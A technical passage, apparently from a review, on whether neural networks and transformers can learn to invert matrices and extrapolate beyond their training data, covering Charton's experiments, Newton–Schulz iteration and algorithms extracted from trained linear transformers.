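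Their proposed explanation is that the weight matrices of a trained network respond mainly to the few directions that the training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce intermediate values that align less with these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases determine most of the output. In the networks they examined, the output from the biases alone was close to the optimal constant.

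The pattern has exceptions. A network's predictions moved away from the constant on images that an attacker had altered to fool it. The same happened when a network that predicts age from photographs of faces was given photographs with speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for noisier photographs, possibly because it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

Straight-line growth and reversion to a constant are compatible findings because the tests move away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues multiply the input by larger and larger factors. Blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch makes it unfamiliar without making its pixel values ever larger. Kang and colleagues' theory likewise covers inputs of length at most 1. Its main results concern ReLU networks without biases, for which f(tx) = t·f(x) for t > 0, so scaling up any input with a non-zero output makes the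 output grow.

The number of input dimensions also matters. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) point out in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that the conditions for their proof of unlimited growth are unlikely to hold in very high dimensions, because most pairs of training inputs are then nearly perpendicular. Normalisation layers may be another reason for reversion, as Rocha and colleagues suggest, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in the intermediate values of networks with and without them.

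Normalisation does prevent unlimited growth. Ziomek and colleagues work with infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, and average over the random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average prediction grow without limit. With one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, it stays bounded for every training set. (The published bound contains the square root of the largest training output. This cannot be right, because the average prediction is proportional to the training outputs. The same method gives a bound proportional to the largest output itself.)

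The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer normalisation, some of the weights that fit the training data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs.

In tests on a sine, a straight line and a parabola, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend from the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off. Levelling off kept the predictions bounded but made them wrong for the straight line. In another test, networks learned to predict a structural property of proteins from examples with a small surface area. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation had an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for those without it.

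### Scaling up a matrix

For every invertible matrix A and every t > 0,

(tA)⁻¹ = A⁻¹/t.

As t grows, the matrix tA moves away from the singular set, since its smallest singular value is t times that of A. Its condition number stays the same, and its inverse becomes smaller and changes more slowly. By these measures, the problem gets easier.

A ReLU network's output on the same ray is eventually tL + C, for some matrices L and C that depend on the direction. Its relative inverse error, the inverse error divided by the norm of the true inverse, is then

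‖t²L + tC − A⁻¹‖ / ‖A⁻¹‖.

This grows like t² if L is not zero, and like t if L is zero but C is not, as for a network that levels off. If both are zero, it is exactly 1. For large enough t, the network is therefore no better than one that always returns the zero matrix.

The table gives the relative errors of three ways to continue 1/x beyond training data between 1 and 2. The first follows the tangent at x = 2, the second stays at 0.5, and the third jumps to the mean training output, ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

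| x | Tangent, 1 − x/4 | Constant 0.5 | Constant 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 81 | 9 | 12.9 |
| 200 | 9,801 | 99 | 138 |

The tangent is the most accurate of the three just outside the data and by far the least accurate at a distance. Its relative error is exactly (x/2 − 1)². The same formula holds for matrices of any size, with s in place of x/2. At sM₀, the linear rule around M₀ returns (2 − s)M₀⁻¹, and its relative inverse error and residual error are both (s − 1)². For M₀ = I and s = 100, it returns −98·I instead of the correct 0.01·I.

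The error from reverting to the mean would depend on the training set. For a small box around M₀, the mean inverse is close to M₀⁻¹, so the relative error at sM₀ would be about s − 1. If the training set contains M and −M equally often, their inverses cancel and the mean is the zero matrix, so the relative error would be 1 at every scale. Kang and colleagues did not test matrix inversion, so whether a network trained on it would revert to the mean at all is an open question.

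Shrinking the matrix brings back the representational failure, because as t goes to 0, tA approaches the singular zero matrix and its inverse grows like 1/t. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, derives that a very wide ReLU network whose training data all lie very far from the origin continues as a quadratic function near the origin. Like a linear function, a quadratic is bounded there, so it cannot follow 1/t.

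ReLU networks can approximate the inverse of large matrices out to any fixed distance from the training data. For 1/x, joining points on the graph with straight lines keeps the relative error below 1% if each line ends at about 1.22 times the x at which it starts. Twenty-four lines are then enough to get from x = 2 to x = 200, and a ReLU network needs only about as many hidden units to produce them. The network trained between 1 and 2 fails at 200 because fitting its training data does not require the kinks where those lines meet.

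Training on examples from a wider range would help only up to the new edge of the data. If the training data end at x = T and the network follows the tangent to 1/x from there, its relative error is (x/T − 1)². With data up to 200, the relative error reaches 1 at x = 400.

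## Tests of transformers trained to invert matrices

A network that writes its answer as text does not extrapolate in a straight line outside its training data. François Charton trained transformers of this kind in two papers, from 2021 and 2022. They read a matrix as a sequence of tokens, the symbols a language model works with, and write out the inverse in the same form. The models are small by current standards and each was trained from scratch on one task, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The experiments still matter here because Charton trained models on several distributions of matrices and tested how well each model transferred to the others.

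### Matrices as tokens

In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) trained transformers on nine tasks, from basic matrix operations to inversion. He rounded every number to three significant digits and wrote it as three tokens for the sign, the digits and a power of ten, so 3.14 becomes a plus sign, 314 and the exponent −2. A 5×5 matrix takes 75 tokens. Charton compared this encoding with three others, which use between one and five tokens per number.

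Training treats the tokens as arbitrary symbols, because the loss depends only on the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. If the correct digits are 314, a model whose top prediction is 315 has the same loss as one whose top prediction is 900, provided both assign the same probability to 314. The model can learn that 314 and 315 are close together only from the examples.

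For inversion, the entries of M were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, and training took more than 120 million examples. An entry with absolute value between 1 and 10 can take 1,800 values with three significant digits, so there are about 10⁸¹ matrices with such entries, and a test matrix will almost never have appeared in training.

Charton counted a prediction P as correct if PM was within a tolerance, usually 5%, of the identity matrix in the L1 norm, which sums the absolute values of all the entries. The best models correctly inverted 90% of the test matrices. A transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly reached 73%. LSTMs and GRUs, two older designs that read a sequence one token at a time, failed to learn the task.

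The test matrices came from the training distribution, so the 90% result does not measure extrapolation or performance under any other distribution shift. The test is still harder than the one Ji and colleagues ran on small boxes, because this training region contains singular matrices, and near-singular ones appear in the test set as often as the training distribution produces them.

### What the tokens limit

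The output tokens encode each entry with three digits and an exponent from −100 to 100, so no entry can exceed about 10¹⁰³. The theorems about locally bounded functions therefore also cover these models.

In practice this bound doesn't matter. If every entry of a 5×5 matrix has three digits and a size between 1 and 10, the entries are multiples of 0.01 and the determinant is a multiple of 10⁻¹⁰. With a nonzero determinant, no entry of the inverse can exceed 1.6 × 10¹⁵, which is far inside the range of the tokens.

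Encoding the output as tokens also makes steep jumps easier to represent. A ReLU network that outputs the entries directly needs a very large Lipschitz constant to go from −1000 to 1000 between two nearby matrices, while a token model only has to change one sign token. This doesn't guarantee that training will find the right rule for changing it.

Rounding the input is a more serious limit. For example, the inverse of the matrix (2 2; 2 t) has 1/(t − 2) as its bottom-right entry. Every t between 2.005 and 2.015 becomes 2.01 when rounded to three digits, but over that range 1/(t − 2) falls from 200 to about 67. If the correct answer is the inverse of the matrix before rounding, the tokens do not contain enough information to determine it.

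Existence proofs for transformers usually avoid these difficulties by restricting the inputs. For example, *NLAFormer* (2025) constructs transformers for operations such as transposing a matrix or multiplying it by a vector, and assumes throughout that the matrices lie in a compact set.

### Condition number as a predictor of failure

*What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), Charton's second paper, looks at which matrices the models get wrong. With a tolerance of 5%, a model trained on general 5×5 matrices scored 89.0% when judged by the residual error and 98.2% when judged by the inverse error. Since only 1.8% of its predictions failed the inverse test, at least five in six of the 11% that failed the residual test were within 5% of the true inverse.

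The matrices that the model inverted successfully, by the residual test, had a mean condition number of 15.8, compared with 640.5 for the failures. Predicting success when the condition number was below 62, and failure otherwise, was right in 98.0% of cases, whereas always predicting success would have been right in 89.0%. Charton had found a similar threshold, 51.5, for the models in the first paper and attributed their failures to "mathematical limitations".

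The two means are not very reliable. Because of the 1/x tail, the true mean is infinite, and a larger test set would probably give a larger mean for the failures. The threshold of 62 is more informative. By the tail law of Edelman and Sutton, slightly more than 9% of Gaussian 4×4 matrices have a condition number above 62, and the share rises with matrix size. The test matrices are 5×5 with uniform entries, but a failure rate of 11% is about what we would expect if the model failed on nearly every matrix above the threshold and almost none below it.

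A rough approximation of the inverse produces a threshold like this. For a matrix with condition number κ, the relative error in the inverse must be below 5%/κ to guarantee a residual error below 5%.

| Condition number | Relative inverse error that guarantees a residual below 5% |
|---|---|
| 15.8 | 0.32% |
| 62 | 0.08% |
| 640.5 | 0.008% |

These figures use the spectral norm, and Charton's norm would change them by a modest factor. A model that returned every inverse with a relative error of around 0.1% would always pass the inverse test by a wide margin. It would pass the residual test when κ is small and usually fail when κ is in the hundreds, with the shift from passing to failing somewhere in the tens.

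Three-digit outputs cannot have an error much below 0.1%. Rounding a number to three digits can change it by up to 0.05% if its digits are 999 and by up to 0.5% if they are 100. So even a perfect method that had to write its answer in these tokens would fail the residual test on badly conditioned matrices. The matrix (2 2; 2 2.01), for example, has condition number 802 and inverse (100.5 −100; −100 100). Rounding changes only the first entry, say to 101. The rounded inverse times the matrix is then (2 1; 0 1), which is no closer to the identity than the zero matrix is.

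It is hard to tell from these scores how much of the 11% comes from rounding and how much from the network's own errors. Either way, the scores support Charton's description of the wrong answers as "roughly right", at least for matrices from the training distribution. They give little information about how the model computes the inverse, because any method with a fixed relative accuracy would produce the same kind of threshold.

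### Training on one set of eigenvalues and testing on another

The more interesting tests use symmetric matrices, because their eigenvalues are easy to control. One can choose the eigenvalues first and then build a symmetric matrix that has them, with random perpendicular eigenvectors. Charton drew eigenvalues of either sign from uniform, Gaussian and Laplace distributions. (The Laplace distribution gives extreme values more often than the Gaussian.) A fourth mixed-sign set consists of symmetric matrices with independent random entries, whose eigenvalues follow a semicircle-shaped distribution when the matrix is large. Other sets contained only *positive* matrices, meaning symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive.

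Models trained only on positive matrices scored between 0 and 3% on the mixed-sign sets. Models trained on mixed-sign sets with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues transferred to some of the positive sets, but the model trained on semicircle eigenvalues mostly did not.

If each of a matrix's five eigenvalues is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, then all five are positive in 1 of 32 matrices. A model that inverted all of these matrices and no others would score 3.1%. The 3% success rate on mixed-sign sets is therefore about what we would expect from test matrices that happened to lie in the training region.

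If the models had also learned that the inverse of −M is −M⁻¹, they could have inverted the matrices with five negative eigenvalues, which are as common as those with five positive ones, and scored about 6%. Apparently they did not learn even this symmetry from positive examples.

Part of the reason is that when a model is trained only on positive matrices, a minus-sign token never appears on the diagonal, in an input or an answer. Dean and Majumdar point out in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices* (2008) that every diagonal entry of a positive matrix is positive, and the inverse of a positive matrix is also positive. But the matrix (1 2; 2 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1, and its inverse is (−1/3 2/3; 2/3 −1/3), so the correct answer begins with a minus sign where every training answer began with a plus.

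This is extrapolation, except on the few positive matrices in the test sets. Training on positive matrices covers only one of the six connected pieces of the invertible symmetric 5×5 matrices, and the singular matrices separate it from the other five.

Transfer from mixed-sign to positive matrices, by contrast, does not require extrapolation. Gaussian and Laplace eigenvalues can take any value, so a model trained on matrices with such eigenvalues has every invertible symmetric matrix in its training region. Any test of that model on symmetric matrices can only make some kinds of matrix more common than they were in training.

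Uniform eigenvalues have a maximum size, so a test matrix with a larger eigenvalue lies outside the training region of a model trained on them. If the uniform and Gaussian eigenvalues have the same standard deviation, about 35% of 5×5 Gaussian test matrices lie outside that region. A single score on that test set would then mix the effects of distribution shift within the region with those of extrapolation.

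| Training eigenvalues | Test eigenvalues | Where the test matrices lie | Inversion result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or Laplace | positive | inside the training region | transfer to some test sets |
| semicircle | positive | mostly inside, but training examples there are very rare | mostly fails |
| positive | mixed-sign | almost all outside, across the singular set | 0–3% |

### Why the semicircle model saw almost no positive matrices

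The semicircle model fails even though its training matrices also have eigenvalues of both signs. The difference is that the eigenvalues of a matrix with independent entries are not themselves independent, but repel each other. The joint probability density that Dean and Majumdar give for the eigenvalues of Gaussian symmetric matrices contains the product of all the differences |λᵢ − λⱼ|, so it is small when several eigenvalues lie close together. The eigenvalues are therefore much less likely to all fall on one side of zero than the same number of fair coin tosses are to all come up heads.

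The chance of a positive matrix is known exactly for small sizes. For 2×2 Gaussian symmetric matrices it is (2 − √2)/4, or 14.6%, where independent signs would give 25%. For 3×3 it is 2.5% instead of 12.5%. For larger sizes Dean and Majumdar estimated the probability by simulation and fitted the formula

ln Q = −0.272N² − 0.493N + 0.244

for N×N matrices with N between 3 and 35. The N² term agrees with their theoretical result that the coefficient approaches −(ln 3)/4, about −0.275. The third column below comes from the exact values for the first two sizes and from the fitted formula for the rest.

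| Matrix size | Positive matrices, independent signs | Positive matrices, Gaussian symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 7 |
| 3×3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 40 |
| 5×5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 8×8 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 10×10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 70 trillion |

Charton's semicircle set is close but not identical to this Gaussian ensemble, whose diagonal entries have twice the variance of the others. If all entries in Charton's set have the same variance, positive matrices are probably even rarer in it.

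A million 5×5 training matrices include about 31,000 positive ones if their eigenvalues are independent, but perhaps only 120 in the semicircle model's training set. Both models have positive matrices in their training region, but mistakes on them add almost nothing to the semicircle model's training loss, so training does very little to correct them. This seems the most likely cause of its failure, though nobody seems to have tested it directly, for instance by adding positive matrices to the semicircle set a few at a time.

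### The explanation that Charton rejected

The condition number predicts failures within one distribution, but Charton tested the symmetric matrices and rejected the hypothesis that it also explains the failures between distributions. Under that hypothesis, the models would fail more on some test sets because those sets contain more badly conditioned matrices.

There is also a direct argument against the idea that poor conditioning causes the failure. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so making all the eigenvalues positive without changing their sizes leaves the condition number the same. For example, (2 0; 0 −1) and (2 0; 0 1) both have condition number 2. Some of Charton's positive sets were made this way, by taking absolute values of eigenvalues from mixed-sign distributions, so each is as well conditioned as the set it came from. When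 a model is trained on one and tested on the other, the test matrices are no closer to singular than the training matrices, yet the models trained on positive eigenvalues fail almost completely.

We cannot tell from a matrix's condition number whether the model was trained on similar matrices, so we should not expect a rule like κ < 62 to hold for a new distribution.

### The same tests with eigenvalues as the answer

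Charton ran the same kind of test on models that output the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix instead of its inverse, and transfer was much better. As Charton first reported, a model trained on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues also works on positive matrices and on matrices with independent entries, and its scores in *What is my math transformer doing?* are close to 100%. Models trained on those other sets do not transfer to matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues.

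This contrast is useful because the eigenvalue function has no singular set. Changing a symmetric matrix by Δ moves each eigenvalue, taken in order of size, by at most ‖Δ‖. The function the model must learn is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1 on the whole space, including where an eigenvalue passes through zero.

Yet positive-trained models also fail on mixed-sign matrices on this task. Leaving the training region is therefore enough to cause the failure, even without a singular set between the training and test matrices. The correct extension to mixed-sign matrices is simple, because adding c·I to a matrix adds c to every eigenvalue. A model could shift any mixed-sign matrix until all its eigenvalues are positive, find them, and shift them back. But the training examples do not force the model to learn this rule, and the output format makes it harder to apply, because a model that has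 seen only positive eigenvalues has never had to write a minus sign.

Inversion probably suffers both from the inverse's abrupt change at the singular set and from inputs lying outside the training data, but Charton's scores cannot separate the two effects. Inversion also transfers less well than the eigenvalue task from mixed-sign to positive matrices, even though this transfer requires no extrapolation. With the condition number ruled out, the reason is unclear.

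### Do these models "merely interpolate"?

Charton concludes that the transfer results refute the idea that transformers "merely interpolate" from memorised examples, because positive matrices are rare in the mixed-sign training sets. With independent signs, positive matrices make up only 0.4% of 8×8 matrices and 0.1% of 10×10 matrices, so a model that transfers to them does well on a kind of matrix it was rarely trained on.

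Charton seems to be right if "interpolating" means finding a similar stored example and adjusting its answer slightly. The ordinary test scores already count against that kind of interpolation. A general 5×5 matrix has 25 entries, so trying just two values for each would take 2²⁵, or about 34 million, matrices, and trying three would take about 850 billion. Even with 120 million training examples, the nearest one to a new matrix is usually quite different from it, so a model that is right 90% of the time must have learned something more general than a list of similar examples.

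The transfer results do not refute the idea that networks predict well only inside the training region, because the training set included some positive matrices. For 5×5 matrices with independently drawn eigenvalues, about one training example in 32 was positive. Even a share of 0.1% is 100,000 matrices in a training set of 100 million, and they are spread over the region that the positive test matrices come from. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, a survey from 2023, overlooks this when it says of the Laplace model that "it has not seen a single such matrix during training".

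In both tasks, however, models trained on matrices with positive eigenvalues failed when they had to extrapolate to matrices with eigenvalues of mixed sign. The experiments do show that a well-chosen training distribution can make a model robust to large shifts within its region, which is useful in practice. For example, training on Laplace eigenvalues works better than training on the semicircle set, even when the test matrices resemble neither. But no model in these experiments learned to invert matrices in one region and then inverted them correctly in another.

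### Later work

Later papers have mostly extended Charton's set-up or studied related problems. For example, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reuses the code and the three-token encoding to test training on synthetic data, but it predicts the eigenvalues of 5×5 symmetric matrices and so does not replicate the inversion results.

*Understanding and Relaxing the Limitations of Transformers for Linear Algebra*, a 2026 conference paper, challenges Charton more directly. It reports that existing transformers for linear algebra transfer poorly to other distributions and matrix sizes, and describes them as "statistical interpolators" that have not discovered a general algorithm. This contradicts Charton's wording more than his data, since the 2022 table also contains many failed transfers.

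Similar doubts have come up about transformers that solve linear problems from examples in their input. In linear regression, for example, the prompt contains input-output pairs from an unknown linear function, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. Earlier work had found that transformers match ordinary least squares, the standard method, and suggested that they implement it. *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) found that the models fail when the distribution of the prompts shifts, which we would not expect from a model that had learned least squares.

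*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in a twelve-layer transformer trained to recover x from a 20×5 matrix A and the vector b = Ax. Scaling the inputs up by a factor of ten made its mean squared error 10⁸ times as large. A fixed number of steps of gradient descent from zero gives an answer proportional to b, so making b ten times as large makes the error ten times as large and the squared error a hundred times as large. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor a million times larger than that, although the matrices A were no harder than before. The paper concludes that the model is not running a standard numerical algorithm.

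*In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) gives a partial theory of which training distributions allow transfer. It studies simplified transformers that see solved examples for one matrix and then have to solve a new system with the same matrix. The model transfers to other distributions of matrices if the training matrices meet a condition on the matrices that commute with them. When the distribution of the vectors in the prompt shifts, the paper's bound on the error does not go to zero even with unlimited data. The first result fits Charton's finding that the choice of training matrices matters a great deal, but the task is easier in one respect, because the prompt already includes the results of applying the inverse to several vectors.

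The 2026 paper also proposes a remedy called RangeFormer. This design replaces the number tokens with a learned projection of the matrix, simplifies the attention, applies the same layers repeatedly and is trained on structured matrices. It did much better on Matrix Market, a public collection of matrices from real applications, which differ a lot from random ones. Since both the network and its training data changed, the better score does not by itself show that the model can extrapolate.

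## Networks that learn an iterative inversion procedure

The transformers in Charton's tests did not generalize to other kinds of matrices. A network might do better if it learned a procedure that works for every matrix. The obvious candidate is Newton–Schulz iteration, which refines an estimate of the inverse using only multiplication and subtraction, so a network could perform one step per layer. How much this helps depends on the starting estimate and the number of steps.

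### Newton–Schulz iteration

Newton's method looks for a zero of a function f by repeating the update x ← x − f(x)/f′(x). The function f(x) = 1/x − a is zero at x = 1/a, and its derivative is −1/x². Putting these into the update gives

x ← x(2 − ax),

in which the divisions have cancelled. The matrix version, which Schulz published in 1933, is X ← X(2I − AX).

To see how fast it works, let R = I − AX. After one update this becomes

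I − AX(2I − AX) = I − 2AX + (AX)² = (I − AX)² = R².

For 1×1 matrices, e = 1 − ax is the relative error of x, and each step squares it. An error of 10% becomes 1%, then 0.01%, then one part in 10⁸. But an error of 150% becomes 225%, then 506%, and keeps growing. In general, the iteration converges if and only if repeatedly squaring the starting R makes it shrink to zero. The condition ‖I − AX₀‖ < 1 is enough to guarantee this.

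Because every step uses the original A, the iteration also corrects earlier errors. If an inexact multiplication puts a nearly finished estimate off by 0.1%, the next step reduces that error to about one part in a million. This is useful for a neural network, which often multiplies only approximately.

### Five steps from a fixed start

Suppose a network runs five steps from x₀ = 0.5 for every input. The starting error is 1 − a/2, so the final error is (1 − a/2)³².

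| a | Correct inverse | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1.25 | 431,439 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.9975 | 14.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.975 | 8.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.0000 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.3333 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −86,288 |

One step gives 1 − a/4, the tangent to 1/a at a = 2. Similarly, the linear rule around M₀ is a single Newton–Schulz step from X₀ = M₀⁻¹. The eight-unit network that Ji and colleagues trained on a small box therefore learned something close to one step of this procedure.

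More steps widen the range of accurate answers. The tangent is within 1% of the correct value only for a between 1.8 and 2.2, while five steps give that accuracy for a between about 0.27 and 3.73. A network that learned the five steps from examples between 1 and 2 would extrapolate well to 3. But it would be far worse than the tangent at a = 5, and it would also diverge for negative a.

The small values of a fail for a different reason. Five steps from 0.5 give the same result as adding up 32 terms of a Neumann series:

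½(1 + r + r² + … + r³¹), with r = 1 − a/2.

For a between 0 and 4, no term in the brackets exceeds 1 in size, so the output cannot exceed 16. At a = 0.01 the iteration is approaching 100 but stops too early; it needs ten steps to get within 1%. Each further step doubles the number of terms, so a tenfold reduction in a requires only three or four extra steps. But any fixed number of steps gives a polynomial in a, which stays bounded near zero while 1/a does not, so the approximation must fail when a is close enough to zero.

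A fixed X₀ has the same limits for larger matrices. It also works for only one sign of the determinant, as does a single recentred Neumann series.

### Choosing the start and the number of steps

The upper limit on a disappears if the starting point depends on the input. A standard choice is X₀ = Aᵀ/‖A‖², where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The eigenvalues of I − AX₀ are then 1 − σ²/σ_max², one for each singular value σ of A. All are at least 0 and less than 1, so the iteration converges for every invertible matrix, whatever the sign of its determinant. Multiplying A by t divides X₀ and every later estimate by t, as it does the true inverse.

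The condition number κ now determines how many steps the iteration needs. Reducing the residual error to 1% takes 9 steps for κ = 10 and 23 for κ = 1000. After k steps the norm of the estimate is at most 2ᵏ/‖A‖, so with k fixed the estimate still stays bounded as A approaches a nonzero singular matrix, while the norm of the inverse grows without limit.

A program can calculate I − AX, where X is its current estimate of the inverse of A, and iterate until the result is small enough. In exact arithmetic, it would invert every invertible matrix to any desired accuracy. The iteration is therefore not limited to a training region, and it works on invertible matrices however close they are to singular. These limits return when a network has a fixed number of layers or uses a fixed scale for its starting estimate.

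A fixed number of steps is enough if something else keeps the matrices away from the singular set. Some language models, including Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, invert small triangular matrices inside their attention layers, using a hand-written routine rather than a learned one. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (Sobczyk, Gottardo and colleagues, 2026) proves that no entry of these inverses exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the condition number of an n×n matrix is at most n². With 64×64 matrices and twelve Newton–Schulz steps, three Qwen models had about their usual scores on a multiple-choice test. With six steps, the scores fell by 3.8, 4.9 and 16.6 percentage points.

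### A transformer that learned a similar rule

Training can produce a procedure of this kind without anyone specifying it. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained transformers to fill in the missing part of a matrix. Each example consists of four blocks,

(A C; B D),

with zeros in place of D. The full matrix has the same rank as A, so its lower rows are combinations of its upper rows. In other words, B = WA and D = WC for some matrix W. If A is invertible, then W = BA⁻¹ and the missing block is

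D = BA⁻¹C.

For example, if the blocks are 1×1 with A = 2, B = 3 and C = 4, then D must be 6. A network that can compute D for every A, B and C can also invert matrices, since D = A⁻¹ when B and C are the identity.

In the training data, A was an 18×18 matrix and D a 2×2 matrix. The full matrix had rank 10, and Lutz and colleagues then added noise to half of the examples. Without noise, A was singular, so the correct answer used its *pseudoinverse*, which inverts the non-zero singular values and leaves the others at zero. The network trained on 20,000 batches of 1,024 new examples, with the mean squared error on D as its only loss.

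The transformers used linear attention, which leaves out the exponentials of ordinary attention. Each layer multiplies three copies of its input together, with trained matrices in between, and adds the result to the input. One layer's output is a cubic polynomial in its input, and four layers together give a polynomial of degree up to 81. Like the five-step iteration, the network is locally bounded.

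To extract an algorithm from the trained weights, Lutz and colleagues first cut the number of attention heads in each layer from eight to one, which barely changed the error. They then set the small weights to zero and replaced the rest with two or three distinct values per weight matrix, checking that the predictions remained about as accurate. This left nearly diagonal matrices that three numbers per layer could describe. Substituting them into the formula for attention gives an update that the paper calls EAGLE:

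A ← A − ηρAAᵀA

B ← B − ηρBAᵀA

C ← C − γρAAᵀC

D ← D + γρBAᵀC

Here ρ = 1/‖A‖², η and γ are constants, and all four lines use the old values of the blocks.

The 1×1 case shows why this works. The first two lines multiply A and B by the same factor, so B/A never changes. The last two lines leave D + (B/A)C unchanged, because D gains what (B/A)C loses. D starts at zero, so if C shrinks to zero, D ends as the original BC/A. For larger blocks, Lutz and colleagues prove that D = W(C₀ − C) after every layer, where C₀ is the original C. The remaining error is WC.

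For C to shrink quickly in every direction, the singular values of A should be nearly equal, and the first line of the update makes them more equal. It multiplies each singular value σ by 1 − ησ²/σ_max², which shrinks large values by a greater proportion than small ones. With η = 1/3, eight layers reduce a condition number of 10 to 6.7, 4.5, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5, 1.2, 1.04 and finally 1.002.

If we rescale A to norm 1 after each layer, this part of the update becomes A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A. Lutz and colleagues identify it as Newton–Schulz iteration for the inverse, though it is more precisely a close relative that drives every singular value of A to 1 while D accumulates the effect of the inverse. Earlier researchers found the same update in transformers that predict a single number and interpreted it as a form of gradient descent.

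For η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the number of steps EAGLE needs grows only with log κ and log log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. The trained networks had different constants, η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9, so this guarantee does not apply to them directly. They also have too few layers to benefit from it fully, because the training matrices had condition numbers around 1,000 and, with η = 1/3, four layers reduce the condition number by at most a factor of about five.

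Lutz and colleagues compared the values inside the transformer with those of the extracted algorithm after each of four layers, averaging over ten training runs. The mean squared difference peaked at 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ after the second layer and was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ after the fourth. The transformer's mean squared error on the task was about 10 × 10⁻⁴, so the match is good but not exact. These differences are averages over all 400 entries of the matrix, so the four entries of D have little influence on them.

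Two restricted designs led to the same basic rule. In one, each attention head had access to only some of the columns, as if the data were on separate machines, and the largest mean squared difference was 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. In the other, the attention layers had to compress their input to five dimensions, and the trained weights did this with what looked like random projections. The mean squared difference never exceeded 0.14 × 10⁻⁴. The rule therefore seems unlikely to be an accident of one architecture or training run.

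### The scale stored in the weights

The extracted algorithm computes ρ = 1/‖A‖² from the input, but the trained transformer has no operation for dividing by a norm, so it uses a fixed number in each layer. This difference matters for extrapolation. Lutz and colleagues found that training sets the fixed number according to the largest norm in a typical batch of examples.

We can use their constants to estimate what happens to a matrix with a larger norm. Let m be the largest norm that the first layer's weights allow for. That layer turns a singular value σ of A into σ(1 − σ²/m²), and multiplies the corresponding part of C by 1 − 1.9σ²/m². If σ = m/2, the part of C falls to about half, as it should. If σ = 2m, it becomes 6.6 times as large and changes sign. The singular value also grows from 2m to 6m in size, so the next layer starts from an even larger matrix. If A has a much smaller norm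 than the training matrices, C hardly shrinks.

This matches the scalar example, except that the fixed quantity is a scale rather than x₀. The training record fits this explanation, since the loss occasionally spiked, typically when ‖A‖ was unusually large. Lutz and colleagues interpret the spikes as failures of the learned procedure to converge.

Other tests covered more kinds of matrices, including ones with heavy-tailed, correlated or mostly zero factors, and matrices with 1,920 rows instead of 240. But these tests used the extracted algorithm and recomputed the norm for each input, so they do not measure how well the trained transformer extrapolates. In another test of the algorithm, on 15×15 matrices, multiplying both step sizes by anything from 0.2 to 2 made little difference to the best result within 200 steps. A fixed ρ could therefore work for norms from about 0.45 to 1.4 times the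 one it was set for, at least if the network had 200 layers.

The extracted algorithm is still useful because a researcher can replace its stored constant with a computed one and run as many steps as necessary. The modified algorithm extrapolates better than the trained network, but the improvement comes from the researcher's changes.

### Imitating conjugate gradients

*NLAFormer* teaches a transformer a different procedure, the conjugate gradient method, which solves Mx = b for a symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues. The method moves an estimate of x along a series of directions, using one multiplication by M per step. The step size is ‖r‖²/(dᵀMd), where r = b − Mx and d is the current direction. The transformer has to approximate this division with an ordinary ReLU layer, so the limits on locally bounded functions still apply.

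The network applies the same block of layers at each step and outputs the solution for a single b instead of the whole inverse. In the experiments, M was a 20×20 matrix and the network was trained to match the conjugate gradient estimate of x at every step. Even when the targets did not include r and d, the network's internal values moved towards them, and the mean squared distance fell from 45.9 to 0.5 during the first 100,000 rounds of training. This is some evidence that the network learned the conjugate gradient method and not just its estimates of x.

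When training also rewarded closeness to the true solution, the network needed up to nearly 50% fewer steps than conjugate gradients. Among all methods that build their estimate from b by repeated multiplication with M, conjugate gradients has the smallest error at every step, in a suitable norm. A faster network must therefore be using something else, possibly regularities of the training matrices, in which case it may extrapolate poorly.

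The tests cover three distributions of matrices, which differ in the spread of the random numbers added to the diagonal of M. *NLAFormer* calls the results "distribution robustness" but does not make clear whether one trained network handled all three, so the results are weak evidence about matrices outside the training distribution.

### When the prompt already contains the inverse at work

*In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* gives the strongest guarantees of transfer. The prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) with yᵢ = A⁻¹xᵢ, followed by a new vector x, and the model has to predict A⁻¹x without being given A.

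The model is a single layer of linear attention, in a simplified form with two trained matrices P and Q. Its prediction is

P · (average of yᵢxᵢᵀ) · Q · x.

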